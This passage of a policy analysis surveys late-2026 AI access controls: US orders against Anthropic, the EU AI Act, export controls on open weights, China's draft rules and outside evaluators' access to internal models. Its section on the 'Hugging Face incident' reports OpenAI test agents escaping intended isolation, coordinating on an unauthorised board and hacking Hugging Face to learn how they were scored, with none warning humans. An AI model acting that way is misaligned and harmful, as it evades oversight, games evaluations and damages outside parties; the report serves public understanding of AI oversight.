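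Some critics of the administration do not object to government control. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to letting the government decide in secret, because that power is easy to abuse. An administration could, for example, name its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's, and the public might never find out. The think tank wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

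Anthropic likewise wants the government to be able to block the deployment of high-risk models, in addition to the mandatory tests Amodei has asked for, according to 高. The company that suffered most from the June order therefore wants something closer to a true licensing law than what the administration says it has created, with written rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Five Democratic senators also asked the White House, just before the August meeting, to explain its standards and to work with Congress on public rules.

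### The European Union's published powers

The European Union's AI Act meets the first and third conditions for licensing but not the second, because a developer does not need the European Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

The Act publicly defines which models it covers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, although a developer can argue that its model should not count. Developers of such models must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and run its own evaluations, for which it may require access through an API or even to the source code. If an evaluation gives it good reason for concern, it can require the developer to reduce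 the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, and for the leading developers it can reach hundreds of millions or billions of euros. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

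A developer in California can read all of this before it trains a model. It can also challenge the Commission's use of these powers, whereas Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no enforceable rights against the US government. Published rules show which body decides, what it can demand and how much a refusal might cost, though some decisions remain unpredictable because the Commission still has to judge what counts as a serious risk.

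The European threshold is cruder than the American one because it relies on computing power, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do, especially as training becomes more efficient. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. The NSA's tests, if they are well designed, should identify dangerous hacking ability more directly.

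The American approach is also faster. Lutnick's letter took effect the day he sent it and led Anthropic to withdraw both models everywhere, while the Commission would normally have to gather evidence and hear from the developer before restricting a model in Europe. Speed would be valuable if a newly released model were helping people attack hospitals, but much less so in a case like Fable 5's, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could already do the same things.

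## Legal control of published model weights

The US government took Fable 5 offline in June with one letter to one company. It could not have done the same to Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, once people had their own copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, argues that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but that export controls can still work "but only at the right chokepoints". The four possible chokepoints are the developer before publication, the companies that host the model, the businesses that use it, and the individuals who hold copies.

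### Where a rule can still take effect

A government has the most control over model weights before they are published. Few companies can train a model near the frontier, officials know who they are, and the developer usually holds the only copies. A law can require tests or forbid release, with penalties that no large company would risk. But the law works only on developers within the government's jurisdiction. For example, the Chinese government was able to review K3 before its release, but the US government had no way to do so.

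Once a model's weights are published, the best remaining target for legal control is the host. Some hosts distribute the files, as Hugging Face does, and others run the model for customers. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a Truth on the Market essay that opposes export controls on models, says that the firms providing access are often the best placed to deal with misuse.

K3's size gives these firms some leverage, because the model is much harder to run than to store. Its weights fit on a two-terabyte disk and take about 31 hours to download over a 100-megabit home connection. If every host dropped the model, a job that now costs $4.50 would cost at least $40 or so, because the user would have to rent a server for an hour or more. That ninefold increase would deter many hobbyists but not a criminal gang.

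A company that rents out servers may not know which models its customers run. A distribution site can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash. Foreign hosts can ignore the ban.

Rules against using a model are easier to enforce on businesses than on individuals, because businesses are easier to find and have more to lose. A government can keep a model out of its own agencies and make contractors promise not to use it, though a contractor may buy software without knowing that it contains a modified Chinese model. Such a rule can protect the business from hidden flaws in a model, but it does not stop attackers from using the model, because they do not submit to audits.

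The American ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, shows another limit. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling its software to Americans or sending them updates, but did not penalise people who kept using the copies they had. It hardly needed penalties, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A similar ban would probably do less to stop people using model weights, which work just as well after years without updates, although better models will have appeared by then.

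A ban on individual possession would be the hardest to enforce. Someone who runs a model on their own machine sends no requests to anyone, so the police would have to search the disk to find the model. Prosecutors could add a possession charge after catching a hacker, but hacking is already a crime whatever software the hacker used.

| Where the rule applies | Enforceability | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
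| Developer, before publication | High | Foreign developers |
| Host | Fairly high for well-known companies | Customers of foreign hosts, people who rent a bare server |
| Business user | Moderate, with audits | Criminals, firms that don't know what their software contains |
| Individual with a copy | Very low | Almost anyone with the hardware |

In *Where the Weight Lies*, another Lawfare article, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. A government probably could not ban models already in circulation without searching private computers on a large scale, but it could ban future models, at least where the developer's own government wants the ban.

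### The American exemption for published material

US export rules mostly do not apply to public information. Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, software or technology is "published" once the public can get it and is free to share it further, and posting it on an open website is enough. If the rules controlled a set of weights, a developer would therefore need a licence to email them to a company in Shanghai, but not to post them on a website where anyone, including that company, could download them.

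An essay in Just Security on blanket bans argues that export controls on open models would end open access, because developers would have to check who each user is, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. The exemption for published weights also has a practical basis. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication.

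The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept the exemption for open-weight models, however much computing went into them. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the Commerce Department's reason for the exemption, which was that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh" the risks.

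The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they were above the threshold, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Controlling a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. Each strong open-weight release would therefore have freed some closed models from control, and a Chinese company could have reduced the number of controlled American models by publishing the weights of a strong model.

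The "paradox" in the LessWrong essay is that the government controlled weights that companies already guarded but not those that anyone in China could download. This description is fair, but a stricter rule would have bound only developers under American jurisdiction, and most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China.

The department announced in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply, that it was abandoning the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not remove it from the regulations until November 2026. The exemption for published material predates the rule and remains in force, but it is a regulation, so the department can narrow it. The department did so in the 1990s, when it kept encryption software under export control even when its authors wanted to give it to everyone, and they sued.

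### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which block publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint. A rule is therefore most open to constitutional challenge when it applies before the weights are published, which is also when it would be easiest to enforce.

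Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. It found the government's licensing scheme unconstitutional because the scheme gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm time limit, and allowed no meaningful review by a court.

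This opinion is the best precedent for people who publish weights, but it is not binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it after agreeing to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It returned the case to a lower court without striking down the export rules, noting that code also makes computers do things and that national security might justify some restrictions.

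*Junger* is still good law in its circuit, but it establishes only that source code has some protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

The First Amendment argument for protecting weights is weaker than the one for source code. A programmer can read Bernstein's program and learn how his method works, but nobody can learn an idea by reading K3's 2.8 trillion weights. In that respect weights are closer to object code, which the *Bernstein* panel left out of its ruling. However, researchers do learn from weights by experimenting on them, and they publish modified versions so colleagues can check their results. A court might protect a small research model released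 with a paper but allow restrictions on a commercial model that writes exploits.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that it is unsettled whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is prudent, since a court could strike down the whole system if the government left them out. The protections would also answer many complaints about official secrecy, even if weights are not speech.

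The classic model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under *Freedman*, a censor must decide quickly. To keep a film off the screen, the censor must go to court and bear the burden of proof, and the court must rule promptly. A similar rule for weights might give an agency 30 days to test a model. If the agency did nothing, the developer could publish. To block publication for longer, the agency would have to persuade a judge that the model met a published standard of danger.

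A film released by mistake can be banned later, with fairly little harm done in between. But if an overworked agency missed its deadline for a dangerous model, the release would be permanent, so a judge could have the power to grant short extensions. The evidence might also be classified, though American judges already handle classified evidence in other cases.

Constitutional arguments matter more in this field than in most, because Congress exempted export controls from much of the court review that agency decisions ordinarily receive. Judges also tend to defer to agencies on such matters, as Cremean (2026) discusses in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. If a developer challenged a restriction, a court that would not examine whether it was sensible might still examine whether it was constitutional.

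### The American dispute over Chinese models

American officials were already considering restrictions when Moonshot published the weights of K3, a model near the frontier in some skills, on 27 July. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* traces the industry's campaign that summer to hints from the administration that it would soon restrict Chinese open models, partly through export controls. The restrictions were to be retaliation for alleged distillation of American models.

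Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* lists several tools the administration had considered. An executive order discussed in 2025 would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department weighed supply-chain restrictions and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Security officials considered an advisory to discourage use of the models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also put sanctions "on the table".

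Liability for hosts would probably have had the most effect. No host can guarantee the security of weights that nobody fully understands, so cautious companies would have dropped the models, and their customers would have had to rent servers or use hosts abroad. The Entity List is less suited to controlling published weights. It mainly restricts what Americans send to a listed company, and someone who downloads a free file sends almost nothing, although Axios describes the list as effectively cutting off American access. Sanctions are broader because they can forbid most dealings with a company. They would deter hosts and investors, though the exception for "informational materials" might protect the download itself.

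Americans who wanted to keep using the models could also raise the First Amendment, which protects a right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it. The government's best recent precedent is the 2025 decision that upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. But the Court relied mainly on the danger that China would collect Americans' data through TikTok. A copy of K3 on a server in Ohio need not send any data to China, so the government would need another reason, such as the risk of hidden sabotage.

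None of these measures was in force when officials presented their framework for testing models in August. According to Axios, the framework explicitly states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once they have been released. This provision protects K3 and every other model already in circulation, but it does not cover models that have yet to be published. It also does not prevent restrictions on Chinese models under other laws. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said that the use of Chinese models was "still being negotiated separately".

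Some experts feared that this approach would help Chinese developers, because they make most of the best open models. An American company that sells a closed model faces pressure to submit it for review, while the Chinese company Moonshot can publish the weights of an equally capable model without talking to any American official. Another Just Security essay, on American technological power, argues that the opposite policy, shutting down open-weight development in the United States, would also push universities, startups and foreign governments towards Chinese models.

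Tech Policy Press takes a position between these. It calls a ban on open models, foreign or domestic, a terrible idea, but it wants their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels, as it thinks closed developers should. American companies could workably be held to this before they publish a model. The United States could enforce it on Chinese companies only through hosts, by allowing hosts to offer only models that somebody had tested. This is a more reasonable demand than a guarantee of security, because a host can arrange tests.

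Sharma argues that Chinese companies give away model weights to sell the services around them and profit from the resulting dependence. She compares Chinese open models with Huawei's sales of telecoms equipment. If she is right, restricting the weights would leave much of the problem unaddressed, and rules on cloud contracts would address more of it.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The proposal, which the Ministry of Commerce published as *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. It is part of a wider revision that also covers biotechnology and solar power.

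| Treatment in the draft | AI examples |
|---|---|
| Export banned | Technology for generating malicious code; models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law; agents for defence and critical infrastructure |
| Licence required | Technology for finding software flaws; models with at least 2 trillion weights or certain world-leading abilities; models trained on "important data" |
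| Automatic licence | Open-source release; deployment on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad |
| No control | Use through an API, app or website; light versions on a user's own device; technology already public |

*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026), gives the 2-trillion figure and lists K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above it. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) is the source for the rules on data.

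A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. If a bank in Indonesia sends questions to a large model in China, it receives only answers, so the developer needs no licence, but the developer would need one to install the same model on the bank's servers. The bank could download K3 without Chinese permission because K3 was public before the draft appeared.

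The US Commerce Department took nearly the opposite approach in June. It treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export, while American rules exempt published weights. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the theory that such use is an export unsettled. The Chinese approach is easier to administer because hosts do not have to check users' nationalities. It also lets Chinese companies keep selling their services abroad.

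The draft would not stop open releases at present. A successor to K3 of the same size would need a licence, but the ministry promises to approve open-source exports almost as soon as a company files. Unlike now, the company would have to tell the government before releasing the model. If officials later wanted to hold a model back, they could end the automatic licence without devising a new system.

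The ban on malicious-code technology could matter sooner. Many general models can write some malicious code, and a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview could write a great deal. It is unclear whether the ban would cover such a model or only tools built to write malicious code. Developers who want to publish weights will need to know, because the automatic licence applies to restricted technologies but not to forbidden ones.

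One part of the plan has been in force since 16 October. Exporters must now register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or come under foreign control. The rule also covers exports that were already under way on that date. Exporters must state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price on the form, which suits a contract with one customer better than a file that anyone may download. The ministry says, in a text carried by 凤凰网, that registration will help it understand demand for exports and guard against risks.

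DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly registered within a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that the two companies had obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to Reuters. The wording suggests that registration is partly an approval, although the announcement describes it as a temporary measure for collecting information. As *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registrations mainly concern future transfers.

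The public comment period closed on 15 November. No final list seems to have appeared by early December, and the registration rule remains in force until one takes effect.

It is unclear how far Beijing will use these powers. Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. It had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, so officials evidently found the risks acceptable. Open release wins Chinese companies users, investors and goodwill abroad, and it helps developers that have too few chips to serve everyone themselves.

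Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because people in China communicate over platforms that check their identity and monitor them, and running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars in hardware. He thinks a threat to China's own computer networks is a more plausible reason. The government has at least considered restrictions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, cites the agency's July story that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. The October draft is milder because it does not restrict hosted access.

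### The European exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act treats open models somewhat more leniently than closed ones. A developer of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights and architecture are public, the developer can skip the documentation but must still adopt the policy and publish the summary.

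The exemption applies only to models with open licences. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or limit who may use the model. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 would not qualify, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use the model. A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for access to the model.

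More importantly, the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the weights used for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For the largest Llama 3.1 this gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The computation used to train Llama 3.1 was almost four times the European threshold, but less than half of the one in the AI Diffusion Rule. DeepSeek V3 has more weights than Llama 3.1, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, yet it matched or beat Llama 3.1 on most tasks in DeepSeek's own tests. A model trained this efficiently starts outside the stricter European rules, although the Commission can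 still designate it as risky.

The European Commission's powers over models covered by EU rules are strongest before publication and weaken afterwards, as any government's do. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, Europeans would lose access to the official download page, but the Commission could not retrieve copies already downloaded. It would also have little control over people who modify those copies. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1, that would be over 10^25 operations, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

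## Models that only their developers run

A developer can use a model for months before anyone else does, and doesn't have to release it at all. Nearly all the rules on access in late 2026 applied to customers. They determined who could apply, where users could live and which requests a filter would block, but a developer's own researchers don't have to apply to anyone for access.

The June export order was a partial exception, because it also required a licence for Anthropic's foreign employees, though not for its American ones. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to show officials a powerful model before giving it to outside partners, but does not call for developers to delay their own use.

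### The gap between internal and public models

Outsiders know that the gap exists but not how large it is. Some of the best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models with METR. Those scores make it much harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in otherwise steady progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this from the public models alone.

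Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The estimate is very rough, but the extra computing power would give a company a large advantage even if it used the same model as everyone else.

The open-weight lag also understates the developer's lead when release is delayed, because the lag is counted from the closed model's release. With a lag of four to seven months, as in cybersecurity, a developer that had already used the model for three months would have had the capability for seven to ten months before anyone could download an equivalent. The same delay matters more when progress is faster, because a developer that improves its models twice as fast as before makes what used to be six months of progress in three.

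### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

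METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence for its comparison is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Judgement of most of the team, using all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
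| Index, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so progress on open-ended work could be slower. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. By that estimate, if the rate of progress doubled, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI assistance.

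Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect in informal polls in October, estimating on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if a model helps someone set up an experiment in an afternoon, they may still have to wait for a training run to finish, and many experiments lead nowhere.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify.

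Anthropic's public reports had left out some of what the company knew. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold in the company's own policy. In May, reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had also accepted that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

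Legislators have also asked to see the redacted evidence. On 4 December Anthropic declined to give a British parliamentary committee the full METR report. That day the committee's chair wrote a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material, but argued that it could still show it to legislators in private. This distinction is reasonable, because Anthropic's competitors would not benefit if the committee kept the report secret.

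### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they communicated through an unauthorised message board and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

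*The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer based on METR's data, counts at least twenty transcripts in which an agent questioned whether to join in the attack or other cheating. In three, an agent considered warning a human. METR found no evidence that any of them tried to.

OpenAI's customers had no part in this, so checks on users, a staged release or a ban on foreign access would not have prevented it. The victim was a company that had not agreed to take part in the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model just before its release would not have helped either, because the incident happened much earlier in development.

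OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the incident at its offices. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they had six days. OpenAI published its own report in August, promising changes to its training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered these good steps but complained that OpenAI had said little about its decision-making or safety culture.

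In September, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to his company's systems.

### Whether internal use should need permission

People who want to restrict customers' access to dangerous models have good reason to restrict developers too. A developer has the newest model and the most computing power to run it, and can switch off the model's filters or use it to build a better one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers a future in which Claude continuously improves its successors, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop at Georgetown University, calls increasingly automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise". For anyone worried about concentrated power, a company that keeps such a model to itself is a bigger concern than one that chooses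 its customers badly. Outsiders also see less of internal use than of any other kind, and the Hugging Face incident shows that internal use can harm people outside the company.

Developers can reply that they have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous. If a law forbade this until an authority approved the model, the authority would have no test results to base its decision on. Early use also gives developers time to build safeguards. Anthropic used part of the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 to improve its filters. OpenAI discovered a serious weakness in its supervision through a test, though the test harmed Hugging Face.

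This is a good argument against requiring permission for a model's first run, but a weaker one against requiring permission for wider use. A few researchers who test a model in isolation expose others to much less risk than a company that gives it to most of its staff or runs thousands of copies to do research. METR's assessment used the date when a model became available to most Anthropic employees, and a law could require approval at the same point.

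Such a law would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test. For tests, approving the conditions would make more sense than approving the model. Some countries regulate laboratories that handle dangerous germs this way, licensing the building and its procedures instead of each experiment. An AI developer might have to show that its test systems have no route to the internet, that someone monitors the agents, and that staff can stop them quickly. Inspectors would need to understand the systems well enough to notice a mistake that the company's own engineers had missed.

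Requiring approval before wide internal use would also slow the companies that had to wait for it, which might benefit developers in other countries. How much this matters depends on how long the review takes and how much the developer would have gained from using the model during that time. Anthropic has redacted much of the evidence on that gain.

### What outside evaluators may see

Without such a law, outsiders see what developers agree to show them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, but the companies approved which non-public evidence the report could include.

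Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six team members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot choose its regulator or end the arrangement.

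The new terms also limit redactions to narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. The November assessment, which began before this change, allowed Anthropic to remove anything non-public. METR's next report should show how much difference the change makes.

OpenAI named four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four study how OpenAI's models behave or how well OpenAI monitors them, but the terms of their work differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Goodfire will study the inner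 workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. They may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish any results about it, so the public will learn nothing from the pilot about the models it cannot otherwise examine. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

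| | May see | May publish | May be refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Its own reports, with narrow redactions and no company veto | Publication of details in the agreed categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved employees | Two reports, with possible redactions | Use of what employees said, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
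| METR at OpenAI | Versions and records of the model from one large training run | Findings, with possible redactions | Data outside the agreed scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their written reasoning and selected tests | One report on released models, with possible redactions | Any further access it requests |
| Government testers | Mostly models that companies offer, sometimes without safeguards | Test results, if the government chooses | Models that companies keep back, where testing is voluntary |

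OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If Apollo's team is contacted by someone OpenAI has not approved, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

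Government testers have a different weakness. Britain's AI Security Institute could show that the Astra models can take over a simulated network, but such a test does not reveal how many agents OpenAI runs internally, what they can reach or who is watching them. The EU can demand documents and evaluations by law. It can also take a model off the market, but that power is of little use when the developer has not put the model on the market.

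### Researchers without access

Most safety researchers have none of these arrangements and must work with public models. Some complain that the filters on those models block legitimate research, including work on how models learn. Anthropic's programmes for security and biology offer little help to AI researchers. As developers' internal models get better at research, outsiders will find it harder to keep up with the companies whose claims they try to check.

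Developers choose which outsiders get access, and they tend to choose the same few. METR has done pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all of which also give it access and tokens. METR depends on these companies but has still criticised Anthropic's reports in public. However, an evaluator that loses a company's goodwill could also lose its access, and few others would know enough to replace it.

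Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model that only its developer runs.

Developers have some reason to limit the number of evaluators, because each person with deep access could leak trade secrets or information useful to attackers. That reason is weaker for hosted access to an internal model, which would let approved researchers query the model without seeing its weights, its training data or the company's messages. They would learn much less than METR's staff do about how the company uses the model, but they could check some of the company's claims about what the model can do.

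## How the dispute is likely to develop

In April 2026 the dispute over access was mostly about one company's caution. By December it also involved several bills in Congress, a lawsuit in California and a White House task force. What happens next depends mainly on how fast dangerous capabilities grow, how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones, how well safeguards and vetting work, and what the American and Chinese governments do.

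### What the outcome depends on

If open-weight models soon match restricted ones, vetting makes little difference, because an applicant whom Anthropic refuses can soon download an equivalent. People will then argue mostly about who may publish and host model weights. If open-weight models take a year or more to catch up, approved users will have a capability to themselves during that time, and people will argue about who gets approval and who grants it. Recent estimates of the lag in cybersecurity, roughly four to seven months, fall between these cases, which helps explain why both arguments are happening at once.

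The faster models improve, the more a lag of a given length matters. Suppose a new dangerous ability appears in closed models every g months, and people can download a model with that ability L months later. At any time, approved users then have about L/g abilities that nobody else has. If g and L are both six months, they have one such ability. If progress doubles in speed and the lag stays the same, they have two, and defenders have to prepare for both at once.

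Safeguards determine how much of a dangerous model a company can sell to the public. If the filters on hosted models work, most people will get the strongest models with a few subjects blocked, and only specialists will need vetting. If someone finds a universal jailbreak for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI will have to withdraw the public version or accept the risk, and the government may not leave that choice to the company. If developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models so thoroughly that fine-tuning can't restore it, that would remove much of the case against publishing them.

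The American and Chinese governments matter most for open-weight models. The US government can restrict American developers and hosts, but only the Chinese government can stop the Chinese companies that make most of the strongest open-weight models from releasing them. If the US acts alone, law-abiding Americans will lose some choices, but attackers will lose very little because they can still use the Chinese models.

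### Forecasts and their record

After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Helen Toner predicted that other developers would follow, making it "the first in a series rather than a one-off", according to Nature's *Too dangerous to release*. OpenAI did limit GPT-5.6 in June, though at the government's request, and in August it chose to slow the release of Astra, as Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported. But none of these restrictions lasted long. The public waited two months for a version of Mythos, 12 days for GPT-5.6 and about a month for Astra.

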